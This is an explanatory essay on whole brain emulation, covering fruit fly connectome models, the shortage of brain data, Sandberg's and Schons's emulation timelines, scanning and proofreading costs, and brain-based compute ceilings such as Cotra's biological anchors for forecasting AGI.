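The fruit fly has far more neurons than the worm, but models of the fly have given better evidence that wiring can predict function. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of an adult female's brain with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading it took about 33 person-years.

Philip Shiu and colleagues used the connectome to build a model of more than 127,400 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The strength of each connection depends on the number of synapses in the connectome, and its sign depends on whether the sending neuron probably excites or inhibits others. The team fitted only one number, the strength of a single synapse's effect, so that strongly activating the fly's sugar sensors made a motor neuron for feeding fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

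They then compared the model with experiments on real flies, mostly involving feeding and antennal grooming, and 91% of its 164 predictions were correct. The model also indicated that one little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, and the team's experiments supported this. Because the model had only one fitted number, it was unlikely to match the results by accident. This is good evidence that researchers can sometimes reproduce what a circuit does from its parts, without a theory of the whole brain.

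However, the tests covered a small part of what flies do. Researchers using automated analysis have identified more than 100 distinct behavioural states. The model also leaves out gap junctions and most neuromodulation, and its neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas real brains are always active. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report that describes these results, although the limitations come from the same report.

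In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of the fly's brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model had over 125,000 neurons and that the body ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The virtual fly walks, turns and grooms itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), it cannot form memories, because the model has no rules for changing its connections. The article's summary also lists "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly, but this figure appears to come from Shiu's tests of neural circuits, which used no virtual body.

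Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, but its own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly "still very much a work-in-progress" and credits the published connectome and earlier brain models that the company built on. The virtual fly is not even a minimal emulation by the definition Zanichelli and colleagues use, because the model treats each neuron as a single point and its connections never grow or disappear.

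Two weeks after Eon's announcement, another group showed why lifelike movement is a poor test of a brain model. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a preprint in which a neural network based on a worm's connectome controlled a virtual fly's body. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain the fly's way of walking. If deep learning can make the wrong brain move the body, a walking virtual fly is not evidence that its brain model is right.

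Comparing activity inside the model with activity inside living flies is more informative. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* ("Scientists use a brain map to predict a virtual fly's movement") (许, 2026) describes a model that allows this comparison, which researchers presented at a neuroscience conference in November 2026. They connected each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that control it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the nervous system. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord showed patterns similar to those in real flies. Activating the same model neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn.

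This kind of work depends on maps that extend beyond the brain. In September 2026, a team from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, Google and other institutions published a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* reports that it contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It is the largest connectome so far by number of neurons, but it maps only structure and does not show how connections change.

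### Larger brains and the shortage of data

Zanichelli and colleagues compared progress in five animals. The table shows roughly how much researchers had mapped and recorded of each brain by late 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recordings of individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Complete | About half of the nervous system |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80% of the brain, usually only a few times a second |
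| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Large regions, but deep neurons are hard to tell apart |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million neurons, twice a second |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than 0.0001% of the brain | Very small areas in hospital patients |

Researchers can record most of the neurons in a living larval zebrafish because its brain is transparent. Vishwanathan and colleagues built a simple model of about 3,000 neurons from a map of one fish's brainstem, and the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. As with the fly, researchers learned a good deal about function from the wiring, but only in a small and well-studied circuit.

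The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the surrounding cubic millimetre, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers need data on structure and activity from the same animal to learn how structure determines activity, and such data are very rare. But by January 2025, people had proofread only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. Schons cites a 2023 estimate that, for a whole mouse brain, the imaging alone would occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years.

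Modellers of mammalian brains have mostly had to guess the wiring. The Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons of a rat's cortex by placing computer-generated neurons in a virtual volume, connecting those that came close enough, and removing connections until their density matched measurements. The model's activity resembled a living rat's in several respects, but the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the resulting brain is realistic only in a statistical sense. A model can also fit one set of measurements well and still have the wrong internal workings. A model of mouse visual cortex from the Allen Institute reproduced how neurons fired in response to moving patterns, but a later study found that its electrical currents did not match recordings until researchers changed the connections.

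*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* concludes that the main barrier to brain emulation is a lack of high-quality experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. The capacity to collect such data has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s, but nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain. Even a worm's neural activity is hard to predict. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. They estimate that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from around 8,400 worms.

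More recording alone will not show how most neurons in a mammal's brain behave, because brain tissue scatters light and microscopes can distinguish individual neurons only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres in a living mouse. Scanning dead tissue has no such limit, so Zanichelli and colleagues expect that anyone emulating a mammal will have to infer most neurons' behaviour from their structure and chemistry. Nobody knows how to do this reliably yet, and the electron microscope images used for most connectomes contain little information about chemistry. This difficulty is the most serious practical reason to doubt the roadmap's assumption that builders can model the components accurately.

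Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting very detailed data on worms, fish and flies, then removing details from the models to see which matter. This would test scale separation directly. The at-a-glance summary suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. These judgements come from people who want to attract researchers and money to the field, but the experiments would be informative whether they succeeded or failed.

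Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a particularly demanding test. Researchers would train a snail or an insect, scan its brain and check whether the emulation remembered the training. If the emulation could then learn something new as the living animal would have, its builders would also have solved the learning-rule problem for that species.

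## When a human brain could be emulated

Anders Sandberg's 2014 model gives a median date of 2064 for the first emulation of a human brain, if there ever is one. More recent estimates start in the 2040s, with very wide margins of error. Sandberg set out his assumptions one by one, so readers can see which ones produce the date and how much it moves when they change.

### Sandberg's model

Sandberg assumed that a human emulation needs enough computing power, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. Emulation arrives when the last of these does:

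E = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

AGI arrives when the first of several routes succeeds, but a route can succeed only once all its requirements are ready. Emulation is therefore less likely to be ready by a given date than any one of its requirements. If three independent requirements each had a 50% chance of being ready by 2060, the chance that all three were ready would be 12.5%.

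The model draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out E, and repeats this 100,000 times. To find the hardware date, it first draws a level of detail, usually close to detailed electrophysiology, and converts this into a required computing speed C. It then draws a budget B for the computer of between $1 million and $1 billion. Sandberg spread the odds evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a budget of $1 million to $10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion. Finally, the model draws a possible future for M(t), the computing speed that one dollar buys in year t. The hardware is ready in the first year when:

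M(t) × B ≥ C

Sandberg generated these futures by repeatedly resampling historical data on computing power and fitting an S-shaped curve to each sample. The curve grows roughly exponentially and then levels off, since physics must eventually limit computing. But the historical data barely constrain where it levels off. In the median future, a dollar buys 7.7 × 10²⁰ MIPS (millions of instructions per second) in 2100, and the middle 90% of futures range from about 10⁹ to 10⁴⁶ MIPS per dollar.

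The scanning and neuroscience dates both depend on when researchers move from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. In the model, this shift happens sometime in the thirty years after 2014. Scanning then takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten, because Sandberg thought it was an engineering problem comparable to sequencing the human genome. He gave neuroscience a standard deviation of thirty years. He thought it was the hardest part to estimate, because nobody will know which past projects it resembles until scientists have learned a lot about the problem.

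For example, in one run a fast enough computer might come within budget in 2055. If serious research starts in 2030, the scanner might be ready in 2042 and the neuroscience in 2061. Emulation would then arrive in 2061, even if computers were cheaper.

Sandberg also ran the model with older computing data from the economist William Nordhaus and with an exponential curve that never levels off.

| | Main version | Nordhaus data | Exponential curve |
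|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of successful runs arrive by | 2053 | 2047 | 2101 |
| Half arrive by | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Three quarters arrive by | 2080 | 2074 | 2129 |
| Chance before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% | Negligible |
| Runs where computing never suffices | 20% | 51% | None in principle |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% | Most runs |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% | Few runs |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% | Few runs |

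With the Nordhaus data, the median is five years earlier, even though emulation is much less likely ever to happen. This is partly because the median counts only successful runs. If computing levels off sooner, some runs that would have succeeded late never succeed, so early successes make up a larger share of those that remain. Across all runs, including failures, the main version gives a 40% chance of emulation by 2064 and 60% by 2080. The Nordhaus version gives about 37% by 2074 and can never exceed 49%. These figures assume that scientists can turn a scan into a working model.

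The exponential curve puts emulation half a century later, even though it assumes that computing never stops improving. This is because a single exponential follows the long-term trend and misses the faster growth after 2000.

Sandberg wrote that other data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically". This is fair if the conclusion is that the chance of emulation could rise from negligible to substantial within a few decades. But moving the median from 2064 to 2115 is drastic for anyone using the model to put a date on an upper bound.

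He also told readers to take the predictions with "a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combines prior distributions that were "the author's own guesses". Running it 100,000 times makes the arithmetic precise but adds no evidence about how long the neuroscience will take.

The model is more useful for showing how much warning people would get under different bottlenecks. If hardware arrives last, they should get plenty, because emulations of smaller animals will already work. If neuroscience arrives last, a breakthrough could come suddenly in a field most people had given up on.

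### Requirements that forecasters may have missed

Because emulation isn't possible until its slowest requirement is ready, leaving one out can only make a forecast too early. Alstott (2014) argued in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that most forecasts cover only a fraction of the technologies emulation depends on, and that slow progress on some of the others could delay emulation. If the known requirements have a 50% chance of all being ready by 2064, and a forecaster has overlooked another that independently has an 80% chance, the true chance of having everything ready by then is 40%.

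Energy may be one such requirement. In most of Sandberg's successful runs, an emulation uses far more power than a living brain, and in some it uses more than the world's electricity production. His model leaves out the cost of this energy. It also sets no budget for scanning, which may be one of the most expensive parts of the project.

But forecasters can also miss better ways of meeting a requirement. In 2015, a year after Sandberg's model, researchers first reported expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see its fine structure. The technique could make scanning a human brain far cheaper. Alstott's argument therefore gives good reason to widen a forecast and move it somewhat later, but it doesn't show that every forecast is too early. He thought forecasters could identify bottlenecks even from noisy predictions if they described the network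 of required technologies in enough detail.

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, considered whether emulation could arrive by 2063. They added a simulated body and environment to the usual requirements of scanning, modelling and computing. They were least certain whether engineers would develop tiny probes to collect data throughout a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. They built four scenarios from these two uncertainties and judged the most likely to be one in which emulation succeeds and people use it for moderately cooperative ends. But the most likely of four scenarios can have a probability well below 50%, so this is weaker than saying that emulation will probably arrive by 2063.

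Concerns about recording living brains were justified. Schons estimates that the best methods collected about a thousand data points per second in the 1980s and collect about a million today. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion data points per second. If recording keeps improving a thousandfold every forty years, reaching that rate will take more than ninety years. An emulation within the next few decades therefore probably depends on using dead tissue to infer how neurons behave.

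### Current estimates

Schons expects emulation to proceed from small brains to large ones. He thinks that with around $100 million, researchers could accurately model a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years. If that works, he suggests the first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

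He describes these figures as optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, which would put it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. Sandberg's median of 2064 falls just before this range and well after Schons's date in the late 2040s. Schons's date is a reasonable early estimate but too early to use as an upper bound on AI timelines.

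The human budget also depends on costs falling much further. Schons estimates that a first wiring map of a mouse brain would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars if software did nearly all the proofreading. A simple extrapolation to a human brain gives about $100 billion for the map alone. A total of $30 billion would be about 35 cents per neuron, whereas proofreading a single rodent neuron now costs about $1,000. The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 website shows the cost of mapping falling towards $1 per neuron by 2030. If this happens, Schons's budget will look realistic, but costs would have to fall much faster than in the past. Since 1986, the cost per neuron for small animals has fallen from about $16,500 to $100.

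*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is a post by djbinder, who trained as a physicist and has worked on biosecurity at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It accepts the late 2040s as a rough date but takes Schons to be describing an emulation with fixed connections, which could not learn. Schons does list changes in wiring among the things any viable emulation must include. But he gives no separate cost or date for working out the learning rules, so his estimate may still be too early for the kind of emulation the bounding argument needs.

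Others give similar dates. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away". The article adds little independent support, because it reports on the project that Schons led, and one of the institute's researchers helped write that project's report. djbinder also relied mainly on that report.

Hardware was the last requirement to be met in most of Sandberg's 2014 runs, but Schons and his colleagues now think the main barrier is experimental data. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a simplified network with as many neurons as a human brain, at 1/120 of real speed. They had to extrapolate its wiring from an MRI scan with a resolution about a million times coarser than a single cell.

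If computing is no longer the bottleneck, Sandberg's model should give earlier dates. But more than twelve of the thirty years in which he expected industrial-scale research to start have passed without anyone beginning such an effort for the human brain. If it started in about 2035, halfway through the remaining years, and was followed by ten years of work on scanning, emulation would arrive in about 2045. That is close to Schons's optimistic date, and neuroscience would then be the main reason emulation could arrive much later.

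### How much work a human scan would take

Sandberg's model treats scanning as a delay of about ten years. Another way to estimate it is to count microscopes. A cubic millimetre of brain contains 10¹⁵ voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that are 10 nanometres across, and a human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. That makes about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. A fast electron microscope images up to 200 million voxels per second, so one machine would need:

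1.2 × 10²¹ ÷ (2 × 10⁸ per second) ≈ 6 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 190,000 years

djbinder reaches the same figure by scaling up from a mouse brain, which would take 20 microscopes about four years. This is a projection, since nobody has yet scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution. Finishing a human brain in ten years would take 19,000 electron microscopes, and djbinder puts the cost of the scan at around $100 billion.

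Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper, but with current equipment it is slower. One microscope images about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so it would need about 900,000 years to scan a human brain. These microscopes are not optimised for speed, however, and another design already images voxels 56 times faster, though not yet at a high enough resolution. If engineers could reach that speed at the slower microscopes' resolution, a human brain scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years and cost perhaps $4 billion.

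Nobody has built that combination. The estimate also assumes that one pass over the tissue is enough. Each pass can identify about four to six kinds of molecule, and Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds. Even 100 would take about twenty passes at five per pass, or 320,000 microscope-years, which is more than electron microscopy needs. Electron microscopy couldn't be used instead, because it reveals very little about molecules. The microscope time for a scan therefore depends heavily on how much biological detail an emulation needs, as does the computing power to run one.

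Proofreading would be an even larger job without better software. In one sample of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's tracing errors. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. Even with PATHFINDER's 80-fold reduction, nearly two million people would have to work full time for a year. Software would have to do almost all of the proofreading, which seems achievable before AGI, given how quickly these tools have improved.

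Researchers also need to learn how neurons compute and change with experience, and the size of this task is far less certain. djbinder considers growing neurons in the laboratory, stimulating them and then measuring their molecules. A million such measurements might cost about $100 million, while 100 million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. It is not clear how many measurements researchers would need to work out the learning rules, or whether the results would apply to neurons in a living brain. The cost figures are rough estimates, many of which djbinder worked out with help from the AI model Claude.

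### What advanced AI would change

AI can speed up the software parts of emulation more easily than the laboratory work. An AGI could trace neurons, design experiments and write better simulations, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and chemicals to soak through tissue. djbinder estimates how long the remaining steps would take after AGI arrives:

| Step | Time after AGI | What limits the speed |
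|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of laboratory neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
| Scan, emulate and test a mouse | 2 to 4 months | Each correction takes weeks to months |
| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

The steps have to happen mostly in this order. A mouse emulation is not a meaningful test until researchers know how neurons work, and nobody would want to destroy a human brain by scanning it before the method had worked on a mouse. If the scan missed an important molecule, researchers could not scan that brain again. djbinder thinks the whole process would take about six months if nearly everything went right, and could easily take more than twelve.

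Even a year seems optimistic. Scanning a human brain in three months would take about 64,000 of the improved microscopes, and manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. djbinder expects factories to build them while the neuron experiments are under way, but they would have to expand production several hundredfold in about a year. A careful team might also test the method on monkeys first, and checking that an emulation learns normally could take months.

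An AGI might find a much faster way to scan a brain. djbinder doubts this, because any method would have to extract petabytes of information from structures about 15 nanometres across, and no known technique can do so in a living brain. But djbinder admits not looking very hard for alternatives, and it is hard to be confident about what a system much more capable than people could invent.

If djbinder is right, someone who expects AGI in 2032 could reasonably expect a human emulation a few years later, far earlier than Schons does. That date assumes AGI has already arrived, so it cannot be an upper bound on when AGI will arrive. Forecasters should ask people who give early emulation dates how much of the work they expect AGI to do.

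### What more money could do before AGI

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and djbinder estimates that annual spending is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars. Schons's programme would cost tens of billions, far less than the hundreds of billions now going into AI. djbinder thinks funding on that scale would bring emulation substantially closer but is unlikely before AGI.

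Some researchers have proposed a crash programme. Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) lists a talk by David Dalrymple (known online as davidad), "Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines". *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion between Sandberg and others, examines the plan he presented there. The discussion's organiser thought the proposal would be "huge if true" and found that few people knew about it.

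Large projects to model the human brain may not supply the data that emulation needs. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project that plans to collect data over five years. Researchers will record volunteers' brain activity with MRI and magnetic sensors while the volunteers watch and describe scenes, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026). These methods cannot pick out individual neurons or synapses, so the resulting model would not be an emulation, even if it predicted brain activity well.

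Money would help most with scanning, because twice as many microscopes can scan a brain in half the time. In Sandberg's model, more money would also bring forward the start of serious research and raise the computing budget. It would do less for neuroscience, where progress depends partly on choosing the right methods and on luck. A small field also cannot spend a sudden large sum well, because building laboratories and training staff takes years. djbinder expects a billion dollars to have essentially no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away.

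Schons thinks a small-brain emulation could take as little as three years, and that recent advances could let researchers map a mouse brain in about five. If a well-funded programme started in 2027 and did one after the other, it would finish the mouse map in about 2035. Researchers would then have to make a mouse emulation work, build thousands of microscopes, and scan and emulate a human brain. Overlapping some of these stages would save time, but emulating a human brain before the late 2030s without AGI's help would still require nearly everything to go right, including the work on learning rules.

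## The brain as a ceiling on the computing power AI needs

Forecast dates for brain emulation now depend mainly on how fast researchers can collect data about brains. Earlier forecasters estimated how much computation a brain performs, then extended the trend in computer speeds to find when a machine could match it.

This approach starts from a compute ceiling, an amount of computing power that should be enough for human-level AI, although a better program might need less. A ceiling on its own gives no date. To get one, a forecaster takes a machine that performs H₀ operations per second in year t₀ and assumes that speeds keep doubling every d years. Machines then reach a ceiling of C operations per second in year:

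t = t₀ + d × log₂(C / H₀)

This is only the year when the hardware will be ready. It is an upper bound on the arrival of AI if somebody also has the right software by then. For emulation, the software comes from a brain scan and enough neuroscience to interpret it, so Sandberg's model requires the hardware, the scan and the neuroscience.

### Counting synapses and scaling up the retina

In 1998 Bostrom estimated the brain's computation by counting the signals between neurons. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal:

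10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because brains seem to be very redundant. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. He allowed that accounting for the exact timing of signals might raise the estimate tenfold, but thought his other inputs were probably too high.

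In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, whose job computers could already do. By his estimate, the retina processes about ten images per second, each with a million points. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

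The last step is the weakest. In the 1980s Moravec scaled up the same billion operations by the number of neurons instead of by volume and got 10¹³, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. Anything the retina does besides detecting edges and movement would also raise the estimate for the whole brain in proportion. Bostrom defended the method by arguing that the retina is probably no more redundant than the cortex, because evolution has presumably had more opportunity to optimise a simple task like edge detection than abstract thought.

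Bostrom used both figures to forecast when the hardware would be ready. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and he considered doubling times of 12 and 18 months. His dates are up to about two years later than the dates the formula above gives.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Bostrom's forecast for supercomputers | When they got there |
|---|---|---|---|
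| Moravec's | 10¹⁴ | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom's | 10¹⁷ | 2015 to 2024 | 2016 to 2018 |

IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005, as Bostrom noted in a postscript. China's Sunway TaihuLight had a theoretical peak above 10¹⁷ in 2016, and the US supercomputer Summit exceeded 10¹⁷ on the standard speed test in 2018. Both dates fall within the ranges Bostrom gave two decades earlier.

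Human-level AI did not follow in 2005 or 2018, but Bostrom had not said that it would arrive with the hardware. He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for access to such machines. His separate "wild guess" that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough by about 2012 was far too optimistic. By 2008 he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

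Moravec relied more on hardware. He wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power", and he had some evidence for this. For decades, AI researchers had worked with computers that ran about a million instructions per second. When their machines became a hundred times faster in the 1990s, programs started to read text, recognise speech and steer cars. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have enough power to match the brain in the 2020s.

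### Later estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at most of the levels of detail in their 2008 roadmap. They multiplied the number of things to simulate by the operations each one needs per time step and the number of steps per second. For electrophysiology, they assumed 10¹⁵ compartments (small sections of neurons), 1,000 operations per step and 10,000 steps per second, which gives 10²² floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s).

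| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Hardware ready, slower trend | Hardware ready, faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| Proteome | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| Distribution of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

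The slower trend follows ordinary computers, whose power per dollar grew tenfold every 6.4 years. The faster one follows supercomputers, for which tenfold growth took 3.7 years. The choice of trend moves the date for electrophysiology by 35 years. The roadmap labels both columns as dates for a $1 million computer, but the faster trend starts from Roadrunner, a 2008 supercomputer that cost about $100 million.

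The faster trend implied a machine with about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s by 2024. El Capitan, the leading supercomputer that year, reached 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. But xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second with less precise, 16-bit numbers. Whether computers have kept up with the trend therefore depends on how precise an emulation's arithmetic has to be. Even Colossus had about a hundredth of the computing power that the roadmap requires for electrophysiology.

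In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) considered how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating it.

The first method adds up the computation needed to model neurons' signalling and learning, which he put at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The second scales up from a brain region whose job a computer can do, as Moravec had. The third uses the physical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Converting this to FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many bits the brain erases per operation. The fourth method compares communication within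 the brain to communication within a computer.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) describes his result as a range from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ for the computation in a human brain. That makes 10¹⁵ look like a minimum, but Carlsmith thought less would probably be enough.

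The most recent detailed figures are for emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a human-scale simulation needs about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The full report considers two models. The simpler one uses the same basic kind of neuron as Shiu's fruit fly model. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments with realistic ion channels, and its synapses temporarily weaken or strengthen with use.

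By their specifications, Colossus has enough processing power to run a brain in real time, and El Capitan, with 5.4 petabytes, has enough memory. But moving data between chips may take longer than the calculations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that processing speeds have roughly tripled every two years, while the speed of links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold in the same time. A computer can therefore reach a ceiling set in FLOP/s and still be unable to run a brain in real time.

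Neither of their models includes long-term learning, which the bounding argument requires. If simulating neurons accurately takes hundreds of compartments per neuron instead of five, the computing requirements would grow in proportion.

These estimates have not converged. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) still gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain, because researchers don't agree on how to count its computation. The estimates in the 2008 roadmap ranged much more widely, from 10¹² for a version of the retina method to 10²⁸ for a theory in which tiny filaments inside neurons do the computing.

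### Why emulating a brain takes more than matching it

Estimates for emulating a brain are usually higher than estimates for matching what it does. Ray Kurzweil gave both in 2005, according to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022). He assumed 10¹⁶ signals between neurons per second and 1,000 calculations for each, so an emulation would need 10¹⁹ calculations per second. But he thought 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to reproduce the function of every brain region.

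Emulating a device can take far more computation than doing the device's job directly. A program that models the current in each of a pocket calculator's circuits needs an enormous number of operations to add two numbers, whereas an ordinary computer can add them in one. The program has to include everything that might affect the answer, unless the programmer knows that the circuits are doing addition. Similarly, people who emulate a brain copy its parts because they don't know what most of them contribute.

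The usual way of running brain models increases the computing power needed, because the program updates every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times per second, even if nothing has happened. Bostrom counts only 100 signals per second at each synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating synapses only when a signal arrives could cut the computing power by a couple of orders of magnitude, which would bring 10¹⁹ down to about Bostrom's 10¹⁷. This works less well for detailed neuron models, in which voltages change continuously.

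A brain also has to work around the limits of biology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, argued in 2021 that an engineered mind should need fewer operations than a brain. Neurons rarely fire more than about 200 times per second, so a brain has to do many things in parallel. A computer can perform billions of steps per second, one after another, and can imitate parallel work by doing the pieces in turn. A slow parallel machine can't always imitate a fast serial one, because some calculations need the result of one step before starting the next.

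The lower figures require knowledge of what the brain is computing. Moravec could use an efficient vision program because people understood edge detection. Bostrom noted that nobody knew enough about the cortex to do the same there. A forecaster who wants a safe ceiling should therefore use the higher, emulation figure, since the lower one is a ceiling only for someone who already has an efficient program.

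### Running a mind and training one

By Carlsmith's estimate, computing power for running a human-level mind is no longer scarce. Each chip in Colossus performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so a single chip may be enough to run one such mind and the whole cluster might run 100,000, but only with software that has to be developed separately.

For an emulation, much of that software comes from the scanned brain, because the scan copies synapses that already hold the results of years of learning. A system that starts from nothing also has to learn, and the figures for running a brain don't include the computing power needed for learning. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* points out that Carlsmith did not estimate this amount.

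One way to estimate it is to count the computation a person's brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, the total is:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Colossus could in theory perform this many operations in under three hours. If a program could learn as efficiently as a child, hardware would hardly be an obstacle. But developers have already exceeded this total. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 10²³ FLOP, or about three years of a brain's activity. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 600 years of a brain's activity. GPT-4 could recall far more facts than any person but still could not do much of the work that people do.

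The comparison is rough, since language models and children learn different things from different material. Still, it suggests that the methods used for GPT-4 needed more computation to learn many human skills than a brain does. The computation a brain does over a lifetime is a ceiling only for systems that learn at least as efficiently.

An emulation of a newborn's brain would still need this computation. Simulating twenty years of childhood at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would take about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, thousands of times the lifetime total above. Scanning an educated adult's brain instead would avoid this.

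### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra did not know how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy used several biological quantities as rough guides, or "anchors". She assigned each anchor a probability and estimated when developers could afford the computation it implied.

At the low end, the lifetime anchor is the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs as a person grows up. At the high end, the evolution anchor is all the computation in animals' nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Scott Alexander gives 10⁴⁵ in his 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and notes that the calculation treats every animal except nematode worms as negligible. Other anchors lie between these two and assume a neural network that needs about as much computation to run as a brain. The computation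 needed to train it depends on whether it must learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years.

Cotra treated the evolution anchor as close to a ceiling on the computing power needed for training. Evolution produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how to build it, so a computer that could repeat the search should produce it too. Like the argument from emulation, this one relies on a process known to have worked once.

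The argument has two gaps. The total covers only nervous systems, whereas a computer repeating evolution would also have to simulate bodies and an environment in which intelligence helped animals to survive. Evolution may also have produced intelligence by luck. Only an intelligent species could ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, so its evolution on Earth is weak evidence that a second attempt of the same size would succeed.

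The ceiling is also so high that Colossus would need about 30 trillion years to perform the 10⁴¹ operations. The anchor gives a date within this century only if the computation available for training keeps growing exponentially for decades.

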